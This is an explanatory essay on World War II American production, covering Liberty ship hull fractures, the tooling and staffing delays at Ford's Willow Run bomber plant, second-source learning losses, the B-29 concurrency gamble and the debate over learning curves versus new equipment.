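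The steel was also at fault. Good ship steel stretches before it breaks, but the wartime plate contained too little manganese, which made it brittle in the cold, so a small notch could start a crack that ran across a deck. J. Harvey Evans, a naval architect at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Invention & Technology that changing the composition of the steel turned out to be the simplest solution.

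The notches came from the ships' design. Waves bend a ship's hull, and the deck carries much of the resulting force. That force passes around openings in the deck and concentrates at sharp corners. Liberty ships had square hatch corners, copied from riveted ships, where they had done little harm. About half of the serious fractures began at these corners, and another quarter began at a cutout in the ship's side for a ladder. The board concluded that ships failed when several of these factors combined, usually when a ship was heavily loaded in cold, rough seas.

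On this account, much of the danger came from brittle steel and square hatches, which a slow and careful yard using the same plate and drawings would also have built into its ships. Thompson found that haste mattered too. Ships that took fewer labor hours were more likely to fracture, which he attributes to poor supervision and to bonuses that encouraged welders to work fast and badly. The two explanations are compatible, since the steel and design made the whole class vulnerable, while bad welds could determine which ships cracked.

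Thompson's correlation between low building hours and fractures may overstate the effect of carelessness. An all-welded hull took fewer hours to build than a partly riveted one because workers didn't have to punch and line up thousands of holes. Cracks could also run farther in a welded hull, so the construction method could explain some of the correlation.

Rushed work caused trouble in the engine room as well. Bourneuf traces most main bearing replacements to engines that the yards had installed out of line. The original design also relied on a close fit between propeller and shaft, which mass production did not achieve, and several shafts failed before the designers added a sealing ring. Later repairs therefore offset some of the time saved at the outfitting dock.

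The Commission began changing the design in 1943. Builders rounded and reinforced the hatch corners and added riveted seams at key points to stop cracks from spreading. In 1945 government agencies and the American Bureau of Shipping, which certified the ships, recommended such changes for all new ships and for existing ones with structural problems. Invention & Technology reports that the number of ships fracturing each month fell by more than 80 percent after the changes, a figure that covers several types of freighter.

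The safer design does not seem to have added much to build times. The average for Liberty ships fell from 53 days in January 1943 to 42 in December, while yards were introducing the first changes. It rose above 50 again in the spring of 1944, but by then yards were also switching to other types of ship, so the rise is weak evidence that the corrections slowed construction.

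## How long did aircraft factories take to reach full output?

New bomber plants took two and a half to three years to reach substantial production, compared with about a year for a new shipyard. The best known of these plants, Ford's Willow Run near Ypsilanti, Michigan, built the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego.

### Ford's calendar at Willow Run

In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps decided that Consolidated could not build enough B-24s alone and chose Ford and Douglas to help. At first Ford was to make only 100 "knock-down" sets a month, kits of parts that other plants would assemble. The government enlarged the planned factory by about 200 percent in 1941, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history, The Army Air Forces in World War II. The new target was 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month.

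| Date | Event | Months after work began on the site |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visits Consolidated and sketches a plant | −2 |
| March 1941 | Ford gets a contract and crews clear the woodland | 0 |
| September–October 1941 | Parts of the plant start production; Ford dedicates the factory | 6–7 |
| September 1942 | First complete bomber | 18 |
| December 1942 | Output for the year reaches 56 airframes | 21 |
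| March 1944 | Output passes 400 bombers a month | 36 |

The dates up to March 1941 come from a chronology by Don Sherman, and those for autumn 1941 from The Henry Ford's museum history *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The plant reached a rate of about one bomber per working hour in April 1944, when workers finished 453 bombers in 468 working hours. *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the rate as one every 63 minutes. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, so a bomber came out about every 95 minutes if the hours when the plant was closed are included.

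Ford had expected to be much faster. *Ford Bomber Plant*, a newspaper item from spring 1942, announced full-scale production for May 1, two months ahead of schedule. In February 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war production, found "virtually no production" at the plant, according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943).

William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who directed production for Roosevelt, had made a better forecast. According to the historian Randy Hotton in USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, Knudsen expected industry to need 18 months to get its tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output. Willow Run took almost exactly the predicted three years.

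### Where the three years went

At Ford's bomber plant, construction was the quickest part. Some of the building was in use after six months, and a shortage of floor space does not seem to have held up production later. In September 1943, union leaders at the plant complained that Ford was putting up another large building it had no prospect of staffing, according to *Running Of Ford Bomber Plant*.

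Tooling took longer than any other step leading up to Ford's first bomber. Ford sent hundreds of designers to California in early 1941 to work out which tools and dies it needed. It produced its first complete aircraft about 18 months later, and many of the tools were still wrong.

After the first bomber, staffing was the harder problem. In February 1943 Edsel Ford, the company's president, told senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that 30,000 remained. Seven months later the plant had 35,000 workers, and it eventually peaked at more than 42,000. Ford predicted that the plant would build 20 bombers a day by the end of 1943, but it averaged about 17 per working day even in April 1944, a month celebrated for its output.

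Ford had put the factory in the countryside, so housing and transport made recruitment harder. Many workers came by bus. A three-level highway overpass opened in 1942, and workers could later live in a lodge near the plant. The number of people who left does not show how many quit because of the journey, so the delay caused by housing cannot be separated from the delay caused by the general labor shortage.

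Design changes caused trouble well into 1943. Factories had to redo part of their tooling for each one, so the changes did not form a separate stage in the timeline.

### Job shops, assembly lines and the cost of a change

Before the war, aircraft firms worked as job shops. *Second Source Manufacturing* (Johnstone 2023) quotes an executive at Consolidated on how the company handled an order for 60 planes. Workers made 60 of each part and put them in a central stockroom. Once all the parts for a subassembly had arrived, they built 60 of those, and finally 60 aircraft. Making each part in one batch kept machine setup time low, which suited small orders. Skilled mechanics assembled each plane in one spot and adjusted the parts until they fitted.

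On an assembly line, the aircraft moves past a series of stations, and each crew repeats a single job. Parts must fit without adjustment, because a crew that stops to file down a bracket holds up everyone behind it. A line therefore needs jigs (rigid frames that hold parts in exact position while workers drill and rivet them) and accurate dies (shaped blocks that press sheet metal into form). Aircraft makers used soft metal dies because they thought these were gentler on aluminum, but Ford chose hard steel, which was more precise and lasted longer.

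Ford divided the B-24 into about seventy subassemblies, compared with roughly fifty for Boeing's similarly sized B-17. The smaller pieces gave inexperienced workers simpler jobs. The Henry Ford's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* describes four parallel lines where crews added noses and tails. These merged into two lines for engines and wingtips, then one for finishing and fueling.

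Tooling of this kind saves labor overall only if the design stays the same for long enough. Suppose a steel die takes 2,000 hours to make and saves four hours on every aircraft. The plant recovers those hours after 500 aircraft, which takes about five weeks at 400 a month but more than four years at ten a month. If the Air Forces change the part after 300 aircraft, the plant has lost 800 hours, and the line may have to wait for a new die.

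Ford made 21,000 jigs and fixtures but used only 11,000, according to Johnstone. It scrapped the rest because of design changes or errors in the drawings. Consolidated had never written down much of what it knew about building a B-24, and its drawings of individual parts did not always agree with its full-size outlines of the aircraft. In San Diego this mattered little, because experienced workers sorted out the differences on the shop floor. Ford had no such workers and had to redo 30,000 drawings.

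### Firms that expanded existing plants

Boeing received its first large B-17 order in July 1940 and delivered the first aircraft of the new model 14 months later. By July 1942 its Seattle plant was making 100 a month, although it was equipped for only 75. Boeing therefore reached its planned rate in under two years, while Ford's Willow Run plant took about three. But Ford's target was more than four times as large, and Boeing already had a site, a design and people who had built the aircraft.

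Boeing's tooling was also mostly new. Mishina reports that design changes had made about three-quarters of its old tools obsolete. The company set up a tooling department in August 1940, took a year to staff it, and had most of its 70,000 dies and jigs ready when mass production began. It was using an extension to the factory six months after construction started, about the same interval as at Willow Run.

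Boeing relied less on fixed machinery than Ford did. Crews moved between stationary subassemblies, and overhead cranes carried the finished pieces away. *Industry may never see World War II production rates again*, by Norris, Sheppard and Warwick, describes a large clock that signaled when each team should move on to the next aircraft. This arrangement could absorb changes more easily. Boeing made 760 engineering changes to one B-17 model and 634 to the next while output kept rising.

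The number of workers limited Boeing's output only briefly. Its direct workforce doubled to about 21,000 in the six months to February 1942, then settled at around 17,000, while output kept rising for two more years.

Consolidated also fitted 50 percent more aircraft into the final assembly space at its existing San Diego site by parking them at a 45-degree angle. *The Production Record*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that each B-24 built there took 24,800 hours of labor in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later.

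In 1944 Ford's Willow Run plant produced 92.6 million pounds of airframe, more than any other plant, while San Diego produced 67 million. But from 1940 to 1944, San Diego produced 181 million pounds and Ford 123 million. Ford's total probably leaves out the kits, but adding them would not close the gap. Willow Run was the largest plant and eventually the most efficient, but it produced less than San Diego over the whole period because it started so late.

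### How quickly did second sources catch up?

Several firms built bombers that another company had designed. Johnstone compares them by "learning loss", the share of the original maker's labor savings that the second plant had to achieve again for itself. In one of his examples, the original maker needs 20,000 hours of labor for its first aircraft and about 4,000 for its 150th. A second plant with a 20 percent loss starts without a fifth of that saving, so its first aircraft takes about 7,200 hours. The original maker needed that many for its 24th aircraft, so even a modest loss puts the second plant well behind.

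| Bomber and original plant | Second plant | Learning loss | Caught up with the original plant's curve? | Beat its best hours per pound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17, Boeing Seattle | Vega, Burbank | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| | Douglas, Long Beach | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| B-24, Consolidated San Diego | Consolidated, Fort Worth | 3% | Yes | No |
| | Douglas, Tulsa | 47% | Yes | No |
| | North American, Dallas | 54% | Yes | No |
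| | Ford, Willow Run | 106% | Yes | Yes |
| B-29, Boeing Wichita | Boeing, Renton | 14% | Yes | No |
| | Martin, Omaha | 36% | Yes | No |
| | Bell, Marietta | 49% | No | No |

Ford's figure means that its first bombers took more hours per pound than Consolidated's first ones had. Vega and Douglas started almost level with Boeing. From May 1941 a joint committee of the three companies shared drawings, schedules and improvements, including those the newcomers had found. The B-24 had no such committee, and there was less experience to share. Samantha Quigley notes that when attention shifted to the B-24 in December 1940, Consolidated had completed just seven. Fort Worth did well because managers and engineers came from San Diego to run it. Dallas relied on drawings from Ford so poor that North American redrew them all.

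The second plants needed long production runs to catch up. They built between 500 and 8,000 aircraft each, and Johnstone doubts that any would have caught up if they had built only 50 or 100.

Low initial hours per pound did not guarantee a fast increase in output. The government signed the construction contracts for Fort Worth, Tulsa, Omaha and Kansas City in February and March 1941. In December 1942 all four were running at 20 percent of capacity or less, and they did not reach full operation until late 1943. Fort Worth and Tulsa were meant to assemble Ford's kits, so delays at Willow Run probably held them back. But Omaha and Kansas City built other bombers and were just as late.

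### National output in aircraft and in pounds

| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight with spare parts, million pounds | Pounds per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 24.6 | 4,100 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90.5 | 4,700 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 314.8 | 6,600 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 758.8 | 8,800 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101.1 | 11,400 |

Between 1940 and 1944, aircraft output rose 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight. Output was still growing fast in 1944, when it rose by 45 percent by weight. The number of aircraft rose by only 12 percent that year because factories were making far fewer trainers and many more heavy bombers. Excluding trainers, the number rose by about 35 percent.

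Measuring output by weight is also biased, because labor per pound varies by type of aircraft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1945) found that a pound of trainer or light transport took about a third as much labor as a pound of combat aircraft. The Bureau therefore counted each pound of combat aircraft and heavy transport three times in its production index.

### Did the shell, the tools or the workforce set the pace?

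None of the combat-aircraft plants that the government authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane by Pearl Harbor, and none was in full production before 1943. Constructing the buildings does not explain the delay. They went up in about half a year, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that a lack of facilities did not cause the late deliveries.

The time a factory took to produce its first aircraft depended largely on tooling. Boeing took 14 months and Ford about 18. Part of this time went to the physical work of cutting dies and building machine tools. Martin's Omaha plant had only half of its machine tools when it should have had them all. But Ford also had thousands of useless jigs, which was partly an organizational failure, since better drawings would have prevented some of the waste.

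The time from first aircraft to full output depended more on people, and more on how well firms could use them than on how many there were. The Bureau's index shows that between January 1943 and March 1944 the industry tripled its output with only 15 percent more labor hours. In 1942 new plants often had nearly full workforces but produced little. An extreme case was the Curtiss-Wright plant in Columbus, Ohio, which was due to start production in December 1941 but didn't start until September 1942. By mid-1943 it had 21,000 workers but had not delivered any dive-bombers that the Navy considered fit for combat, according to Time's *Truman v. a Giant*.

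Managers were scarcer than workers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to a study cited in The Army Air Forces in World War II, the time needed to expand and train management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". Officials at the time disagreed about the cause of late deliveries. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed management, while the Air Forces blamed shortages of materials.

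If management was the main limit, much of the second 18 months at Willow Run was organizational delay that better managers could have shortened. There is less reason to think they could have shortened the time before the first aircraft. Boeing had an existing factory, a proven design and experienced staff, and it still needed more than a year between a large order and its first delivery.

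## Did starting production before the design was finished save time?

Boeing spent more than a year tooling up for the B-17, a bomber it already knew how to build. If the Army had waited for a new bomber to pass its flight tests before ordering the tools, that year would have been added to the testing time. The Army could avoid much of the wait by ordering the factory and its tools while engineers were still designing the aircraft. Weapons planners call this overlap of development and production *concurrency*. The builders of the Pentagon also overlapped design and construction.

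### How much time an overlap can save

The makers of a hypothetical bomber need 20 months to design it and build a prototype, 8 months to test it in flight, and 18 months to build and equip a factory. If they take these steps one after another, the factory is ready in month 46. If they start on the factory in month 10, working from unfinished drawings, it is ready in month 28, just as the flight tests end. The overlap saves 18 months of organizational delay without shortening any of the steps.

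When production starts early, tests can reveal a fault after the makers have built the tools. Suppose the wing needs a stronger spar, the beam that runs along its length. Before tooling began, engineers would only have had to redraw the spar and the parts that attach to it. Once production is under way, toolmakers must also alter or scrap jigs and dies, as Ford's did at Willow Run, and suppliers must scrap the spars they have in stock. Workers must correct every half-built wing on the line. Finished aircraft need the most work, because mechanics have to open up the wing before they can strengthen it.

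The table adds made-up figures for this rework. They leave out the time and cost of the redesign itself, which the makers would face on either schedule.

| What the flight tests reveal | Chance | Delay from rework | Cost of rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small faults | 75% | 2 months | $8 million |
| A fault in a major part | 25% | 22 months | $60 million |
| Average | | 7 months | $21 million |

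On average, rework uses up 7 of the 18 months gained by the overlap, so the makers save 11 months at a cost of $21 million, or about $1.9 million for each month saved. That is a good price only if the bomber is badly needed. The makers also run a one-in-four risk of finishing four months later than if they had waited.

Overlapping design and production also requires enough engineers to do both at once. In the summer of 1940, manufacturers complained that development projects were taking engineers they needed for production. *The Quest for Better Weapons*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army's air arm, responded in September by ordering his staff to postpone such projects until deliveries were back on schedule.

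### Why factories kept building outdated versions

Even fully tested aircraft needed further changes once they entered combat. Crews wanted more armor, guns and fuel, and aircraft needed protection from sand in the desert and cold in the Arctic. Introducing each change on the assembly line would have slowed production, so the Army had factories keep building a standard model and left the changes to the modification centers.

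Boeing's Seattle plant kept fitting an outdated tail-gun position to B-17G bombers after engineers had designed a better one, according to General Aviation News. Mechanics at a center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, then removed the old tail and attached the new one. This wasted labor, but the Seattle line kept moving.

The Cheyenne center opened first, in January 1942. The Army had expected aircraft manufacturers to run the centers, but they were too busy, so it turned to airlines, which had maintenance shops. Twelve centers were working by July, and 28 operated at some point in the war. The government spent $100 million on buildings and equipment for 21 of them.

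Factory statistics left out the work of modifying finished aircraft, but the missing labor was probably a small share of the total. According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, modification centers employed just over 45,000 people at their peak. That was about 3.5 percent of the workforce at the main airframe, engine and propeller contractors, which had more than 1.3 million workers in December 1943. The true share was higher, because Army depots also modified aircraft. Two depots in Europe, with 28,000 men, spent most of their resources on modifications. Changes to a single aircraft took from a dozen hours to many hundreds. Even 900 hours would have been only about 5 percent of the labor that went into a B-17 at Seattle in January 1944.

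The missing delay could be much larger. In January 1945, more than 900 new B-24s had been delivered but were parked around the country waiting for modification, equal to two months of peak production at Willow Run.

The official historians argue that, before 1944, the Army could not have cut this work much without unacceptable delays in production. Consistent with that view, the Army began moving more of the changes onto the assembly lines in the summer of 1944, when it was confident of getting enough aircraft and could risk slowing the lines.

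### The B-29 gamble

The United States built the B-29 bomber to reach Japan. It weighed twice as much as a B-17 and had a pressurized cabin, remote-controlled gun turrets and a new type of engine. The Air Corps put it into production long before anyone knew whether it would fly well.

| Step | Date | Months after prototype contract |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for prototypes | September 1940 | 0 |
| Boeing gets authority to start production | May 1941 | 8 |
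| First flight | September 1942 | 24 |
| Second prototype crashes | February 1943 | 29 |
| First production aircraft | July 1943 | 34 |
| 97 built, of which 16 are serviceable | January 1944 | 40 |
| About 150 have left for India | End of April 1944 | 43 |
| First raid on Japan | June 1944 | 45 |

The Air Corps authorized production of the B-29 when it had only blueprints and a wooden mock-up. By the first flight, 16 months later, it had 1,664 of the bombers on order, according to *The VLR Project*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Officials called the program "the three-billion-dollar gamble". It needed new factories in Washington State, Kansas, Georgia and Nebraska because Boeing's existing plants were full of B-17 work.

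The engines nearly wrecked the program. They often failed or caught fire during test flights in late 1942, as Ortensie, a historian with the Air Force Materiel Command, recounts in *FLASHBACK*. On February 18, 1943, an engine fire spread into the wings of the second prototype, which crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed the test pilot Edmund Allen, ten others on board and twenty people on the ground. Investigators found that the engines were defective and the manufacturer's quality control was unacceptable.

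The crash set the program back several months while engineers reduced the risk of fire. A third prototype made eight successful flights in June, and the first production B-29 came off the line in July. Boeing was therefore building bombers for delivery while its engineers were still finding faults in them. Workers corrected faults on the line as they appeared, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* notes that the same corrections were hard to make at the other plants. New B-29s flew straight from the factory to modification centers, which had so little hangar space that mechanics worked outdoors in any weather.

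The Army accepted its hundredth B-29 in January 1944, according to Nuclear Companion's *Manufacturing Marvel*, but only about one in six of the bombers could fly. Arnold went to Kansas in early March and found that nobody could say where missing parts were. He called the program "void of organization, management, and leadership".

The effort that followed became known as the Battle of Kansas. Arnold made the B-29 the Army Air Forces' top priority and ordered suppliers to put its missing parts ahead of all other work. Vincent (2026), writing for a bomber veterans' association, describes five weeks of round-the-clock work at five Kansas airfields. Mechanics pulled out the engines and rebuilt them with better cooling and new exhaust valves. They removed the wing skin, strengthened the structure underneath and riveted the skin back on. They also resoldered the electrical plugs and replaced the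 rudders. It was so cold that some mechanics could work for only 20 minutes at a time.

Boeing's Wichita plant lent 600 production workers. If they worked 60 hours a week for five weeks, they spent about 1,200 hours on each of the 150 aircraft. Army mechanics and other specialists did much of the remaining work. Even if they worked ten times as many hours as the Wichita workers, the total would have been about 13,000 hours per bomber. Vincent reports that each of the first hundred B-29s built at Wichita took 157,000 hours. The emergency work therefore added little to the labor in each bomber, though unfinished aircraft had stood idle for months.

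Much of that waiting had organizational causes, since a change of priorities and a senior officer on site got the parts moving within weeks. The engine problems took longer to fix. On the way to India, five B-29s crashed near Karachi within two days as their engines failed in the heat. Safety officers attributed 14 of the 29 B-29 crashes up to May 1944 directly to the engines and related systems. Army engineers blamed some of the bad valve parts on the pressure to meet delivery dates, so the rush to production had created faults as well as exposing them.

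### How much time did the gamble save?

Arnold estimated that normal procedures could not deliver the B-29 before 1945. According to the official history, planners had expected five years between the preliminary designs and the first units going overseas, but it took four.

The B-17's history gives a rough check on these figures. The Air Corps waited six months after the B-17's first successful test flight before ordering thirteen of the bombers. If it had waited as long with the B-29, it would have ordered production in about March 1943. Boeing took 14 months to deliver its first mass-produced B-17 from an existing plant, and Ford took 18 months to build a plant and finish a B-24. At those speeds, the first production B-29 would have appeared between May and September 1944, 10 to 14 months later than it did.

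About 150 B-29s had left for India by the end of April 1944, after rework in Kansas. The overlapped program therefore had a force overseas before a serial program would probably have finished its first production bomber. Factory deliveries made the B-29 look ready months before it was, but that delay used up only part of the time saved by overlapping. A serial program might have made up some of the remaining time, because a tested design would have needed fewer changes between factory and combat. If that stage had taken 11 months, as it did in the real program, the first raid would have come between April and August 1945, the month Japan surrendered.

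The B-29's early arrival achieved little in the first months. Of the 68 bombers that took off for the June 1944 raid, 47 reached the target, a steelworks, and did only slight damage. Seven were lost, most of them through operational failures. The force flew from China, and transport aircraft had to carry its supplies over the Himalayas. Having the bomber early became more valuable from October, when a second force began setting up in the Mariana Islands, which were within range of Tokyo and much easier to supply. By November the Army had accepted 1,000 B-29s.

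Building the B-29 quickly also took resources from other programs. One B-29 airframe used as much material, by weight, as eleven P-51 fighters. In January 1945, 900 B-24s sat parked, partly because modification centers were concentrating on the B-29.

The gamble on the B-29 worked, but any estimate of what concurrency usually gains must also include the B-32. The Air Corps ordered this rival bomber from Consolidated as insurance on the same day it ordered Boeing's prototypes. The B-32 flew two weeks before the B-29, but it handled badly and needed a redesign. The Army still ordered almost 2,000 in 1943 and 1944, before service-testing any of them. *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, also in The Army Air Forces in World War II, records that Consolidated had built 118 by the end of August 1945 and that only fifteen saw combat.

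### Fast prototypes and useful weapons

Some wartime prototypes were built very quickly. The table compares how long four aircraft took to make their first flight with how long they took to become useful in war.

| Aircraft | Design begun | Months to first flight | Months to 500th delivery | Months to effective use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-26 bomber | June 1939 | 17 | 37 | about 42 (North Africa, late 1942) |
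| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | 7 or less | 24 | 43 (first long escort mission, December 1943) |
| B-29 bomber | June 1940 | 27 | 49 | 48 (first raid on Japan, June 1944) |
| P-47 fighter | July 1940 | 10 | 29 | 33 (first combat, April 1943) |

The P-51 went from the start of design to first flight at least 20 months faster than the B-29, but it reached its most important role only five months faster. North American Aviation had designed it for the British, who used it to support ground troops. It became a high-altitude fighter only after engineers replaced its engine with the Rolls-Royce Merlin. Extra fuel tanks then let it escort bombers deep into Germany. The new engine delayed production through the winter of 1942–43. Much of the earlier delay was organizational, because the Army had based its plans on other fighters and took little interest in this one. Arnold later admitted it was "the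 Air Force's own fault" that the P-51 did not arrive sooner.

Lockheed built the XP-80, a prototype jet fighter, in about five months in 1943. It flew in January 1944, but no P-80 fought before the war ended. A firm can build one prototype by hand with whatever engine it can get, but equipping a fighter force takes many engines. American manufacturers delivered only 901 jet engines during the war, compared with more than 800,000 aircraft engines of all kinds.

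The Air Corps ordered the B-26 from drawings in September 1939, without an experimental prototype. Production began about 17 months later, but the aircraft had accidents from the first deliveries, and pilots named it the "Widow Maker". In the spring of 1942 the Army stopped production until the manufacturer had made several changes, including a larger wing. It considered scrapping the bomber twice more that year, in July and October. By the end of the year, B-26 units were operating successfully in North Africa, helped by better pilot training and the new wing.

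The B-25, a similar bomber, went into production at about the same time, also without an experimental prototype. It became a favorite with pilots and reached combat in large numbers before the B-26 did. The Army took much the same risk with both aircraft, so the difference came from the designs. Officials could not have known in advance which of the two would need a new wing.

Among the Army's main combat aircraft, six types designed before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th delivery, and five later types took about three. Starting production before the design was finished probably explains part of the difference, but so do larger orders. A manufacturer with a peacetime contract for a few dozen aircraft could not reach its 500th delivery until it received more orders.

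### What later weapons programs add

American defense officials kept changing their minds about concurrency after the war. They encouraged it in the 1960s, then adopted a policy of "fly before buy" in 1969 after trouble with the C-5 transport aircraft and other programs. In 1977 an advisory board recommended going back to concurrency because weapons were taking longer than ever to develop.

*Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, tested whether weapons programs went worse when development and production overlapped. Glass measured concurrency as the share of a weapon's initial field testing scheduled for after officials approved production. Across 14 programs from the 1970s, the correlation between concurrency and growth in unit cost was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few programs, that could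 easily be chance. The correlation with schedule delay was 0.12. The 1977 board had reviewed 62 programs going back to 1940 and found no link between concurrency and whether a program met its goals for cost, schedule and performance.

Both studies judged each program against its own plan, so overlapping may still save time despite these findings. Suppose a concurrent program is planned to take five years and takes seven, while a serial one is planned to take eight and takes nine. The concurrent program slips further behind schedule but still delivers two years sooner. As Glass points out, the Defense Department did not submit a nonconcurrent plan alongside a concurrent one, so analysts had no direct way to measure any time saved.

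The results of individual programs varied as widely as those of the wartime bombers. The Army approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant delays or cost increases. The Army also bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns before tests cast doubt on how well they worked, and that program ended in 1985.

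In May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, opposed the practice. *Weapon Systems* (1990) cites advanced weapons that did not perform as intended after the Pentagon began producing them without successful critical tests. The GAO also argued that the country's security had improved enough for the Pentagon to wait until it knew whether a weapon worked. The Air Corps could not count on having that time in May 1941, when it ordered the B-29 from blueprints.

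## Did experience or new equipment account for the gains?

After a wartime plant delivered its first ship or aircraft, it usually needed less and less labor to build each one that followed. One explanation is that its workers and managers learned from every unit they built. Another is that the plant received better equipment over the same months. More recent research adds that heavy orders pushed managers to look for better methods. The three explanations have different implications for how fast a plant can improve.

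### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a given model at a given plant falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Applied to labor, the rule is:

*hours for unit n = hours for unit 1 × n^−b*

The exponent *b* sets how quickly the hours fall. When *n* doubles, the hours are multiplied by 2^−b, so they fall by a fraction 1 − 2^−b. *Discussion* (Chodorow-Reich, 2021) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow on learning from experience. Arrow put Wright's exponent at one-third, which means a fall of about 21 percent per doubling.

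Suppose a yard's first ship takes 1,000,000 hours and the hours per ship fall by 20 percent each time the total number of ships built doubles, so that *b* is about 0.32. The second ship takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000, the eighth 512,000 and the hundredth about 227,000. The second ship takes 200,000 fewer hours than the first, but the two-hundredth takes only about 45,000 fewer than the hundredth.

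Wright ran American aircraft production during the war. He reputedly used his own rule to forecast costs (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*).

Allan Searle, who studied the wartime shipyards in 1945, found that labor hours per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling of a yard's output. With a 12 percent reduction per doubling, the hundredth ship takes 43 percent as many hours as the first, compared with 16 percent if the reduction is 24 percent.

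The Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for the nine largest Liberty builders fall within Searle's range, but the rate of improvement was not constant. Hours per ship fell by about 14 percent per doubling of cumulative output between the first group of ten ships and the fifth, and by about 22 percent per doubling between the fifth and the twentieth, if each group is treated as one ship at its midpoint. Only four yards built enough ships to reach the twentieth group, and they may have been better than the rest. A yard that received larger cranes and more prefabrication space partway through the program would also show faster improvement later on.

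### The Liberty ship debate

In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate experience from the other things that raise a shipyard's output. Thompson gives Rapping's equation, which in simplified notation is:

*output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ*

Output is a yard's deliveries in one month, measured in deadweight tons. *W* is the number of ways, Rapping's measure of capital, *L* is hours of labor, and *Y* is the yard's experience, measured as everything it had delivered before that month. The term with *t* allows output to grow with calendar time, and *A* is a constant. Each of the exponents α, β and γ gives the percentage by which output rises when the input it is attached to rises by 1 percent. If γ is 0.23, for example, a yard with twice the experience produces about 17 percent more from the same ways and labor.

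That was Rapping's average over six versions of the equation, fitted to data from fifteen yards. The estimates ranged from 11 to 34 percent more output per doubling. With labor held fixed, that means 10 to 25 percent fewer hours per ton, close to Searle's range. Calendar time had no significant effect, so yards did not seem to improve just because time passed. Argote, Beckman and Epple added labor turnover to the analysis in 1990, and Rapping's main findings held up. In 1993 the economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty ships "the best evidence I know of" on productivity growth on the job, and praised "the cleanness of the experiment".

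Both studies, however, measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, which hardly changed after the yard opened. Thompson searched the Maritime Commission's records for the equipment each yard had and found that the amount supporting each way varied widely. The table compares four yards whose productivity was above average in their twelfth round of ships with three that were below average.

| Average per way | Four more productive yards | Three less productive yards |
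|---|---|---|
| Crane capacity | 41 tons | 27 tons |
| Machinery and equipment | $682,000 | $558,000 |
| Prefabrication space | 44,500 square feet | 27,700 square feet |

Seven yards are too few to prove much, and one of them, Bethlehem-Fairfield, does not fit the pattern. It had spent more on machinery per way than any of the others but was among the less productive. The comparison also does not show how any single yard improved.

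Thompson examined investment at Calship. The Commission's first two approvals, in early 1941, gave the yard $9.1 million for fourteen ways and the facilities around them, about a third of what it eventually approved. Most of the later approvals came after the yard had started building ships, and they included $4.7 million for prefabrication, welding and larger cranes and another $4.7 million mainly to prepare the yard for Victory ships. Capital and cumulative output therefore rose together, so an equation that includes cumulative output but not capital will attribute the effect of new equipment to experience.

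Defenders of the learning explanation could reply that experience caused the investment, because managers found out which equipment they lacked only by building ships. Thompson argues that the timing does not fit this explanation, because each major investment followed an unexpected increase in orders. The January 1942 approval for prefabrication and welding, for instance, came on the same day as a contract for 109 more ships.

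This is good evidence that orders released the money, but weaker evidence about who decided what to buy. Vice Admiral Vickery told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". He also went from yard to yard telling managers what other yards did better. Some of the equipment was therefore a result of what people had learned from earlier ships, and no accounting method can credit the gains from it wholly to experience or wholly to new equipment.

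Thompson's 1997 draft argued strongly for equipment over experience. It attributed perhaps half of the growth in labor productivity to the poor results on the first dozen or so ships, which crews had built in unfinished yards. For Calship, once Thompson had accounted for capital, capacity use, employment and a decline in quality (measured by hull fractures), he found "almost nothing left to be explained by learning by doing".

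The version Thompson published in 2001 is more moderate. Before he included his capital data, doubling a yard's experience appeared to raise its output by 41 percent. With those data, the figure fell to about 22 percent, and investment explained up to half of the increase in productivity. Producing 22 percent more from the same labor is still a large gain, equivalent to about 18 percent fewer hours per ship with each doubling, which is in the middle of Searle's range.

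The published estimate is a better guide than the draft's accounting, which covered one yard and treated some changes as separate from experience when experience could have helped cause them. Even so, the ship evidence no longer supports the older view that yards improved mainly through practice with the same equipment.

Searle also found that the rate of improvement differed more between yards than between ship types within a yard. Lafond and colleagues take this as a sign that management mattered. But the yards differed in cranes and floor space too, so better equipment could explain some of the variation.

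### Aircraft plants and the pressure of orders

After the war, the economist Armen Alchian studied airframe production for RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. His reports and others from RAND suggested that experience had a strong effect. In the 1950s, other analysts objected that the wartime airframe data were too aggregated and unreliable to show how much of the improvement came from learning.

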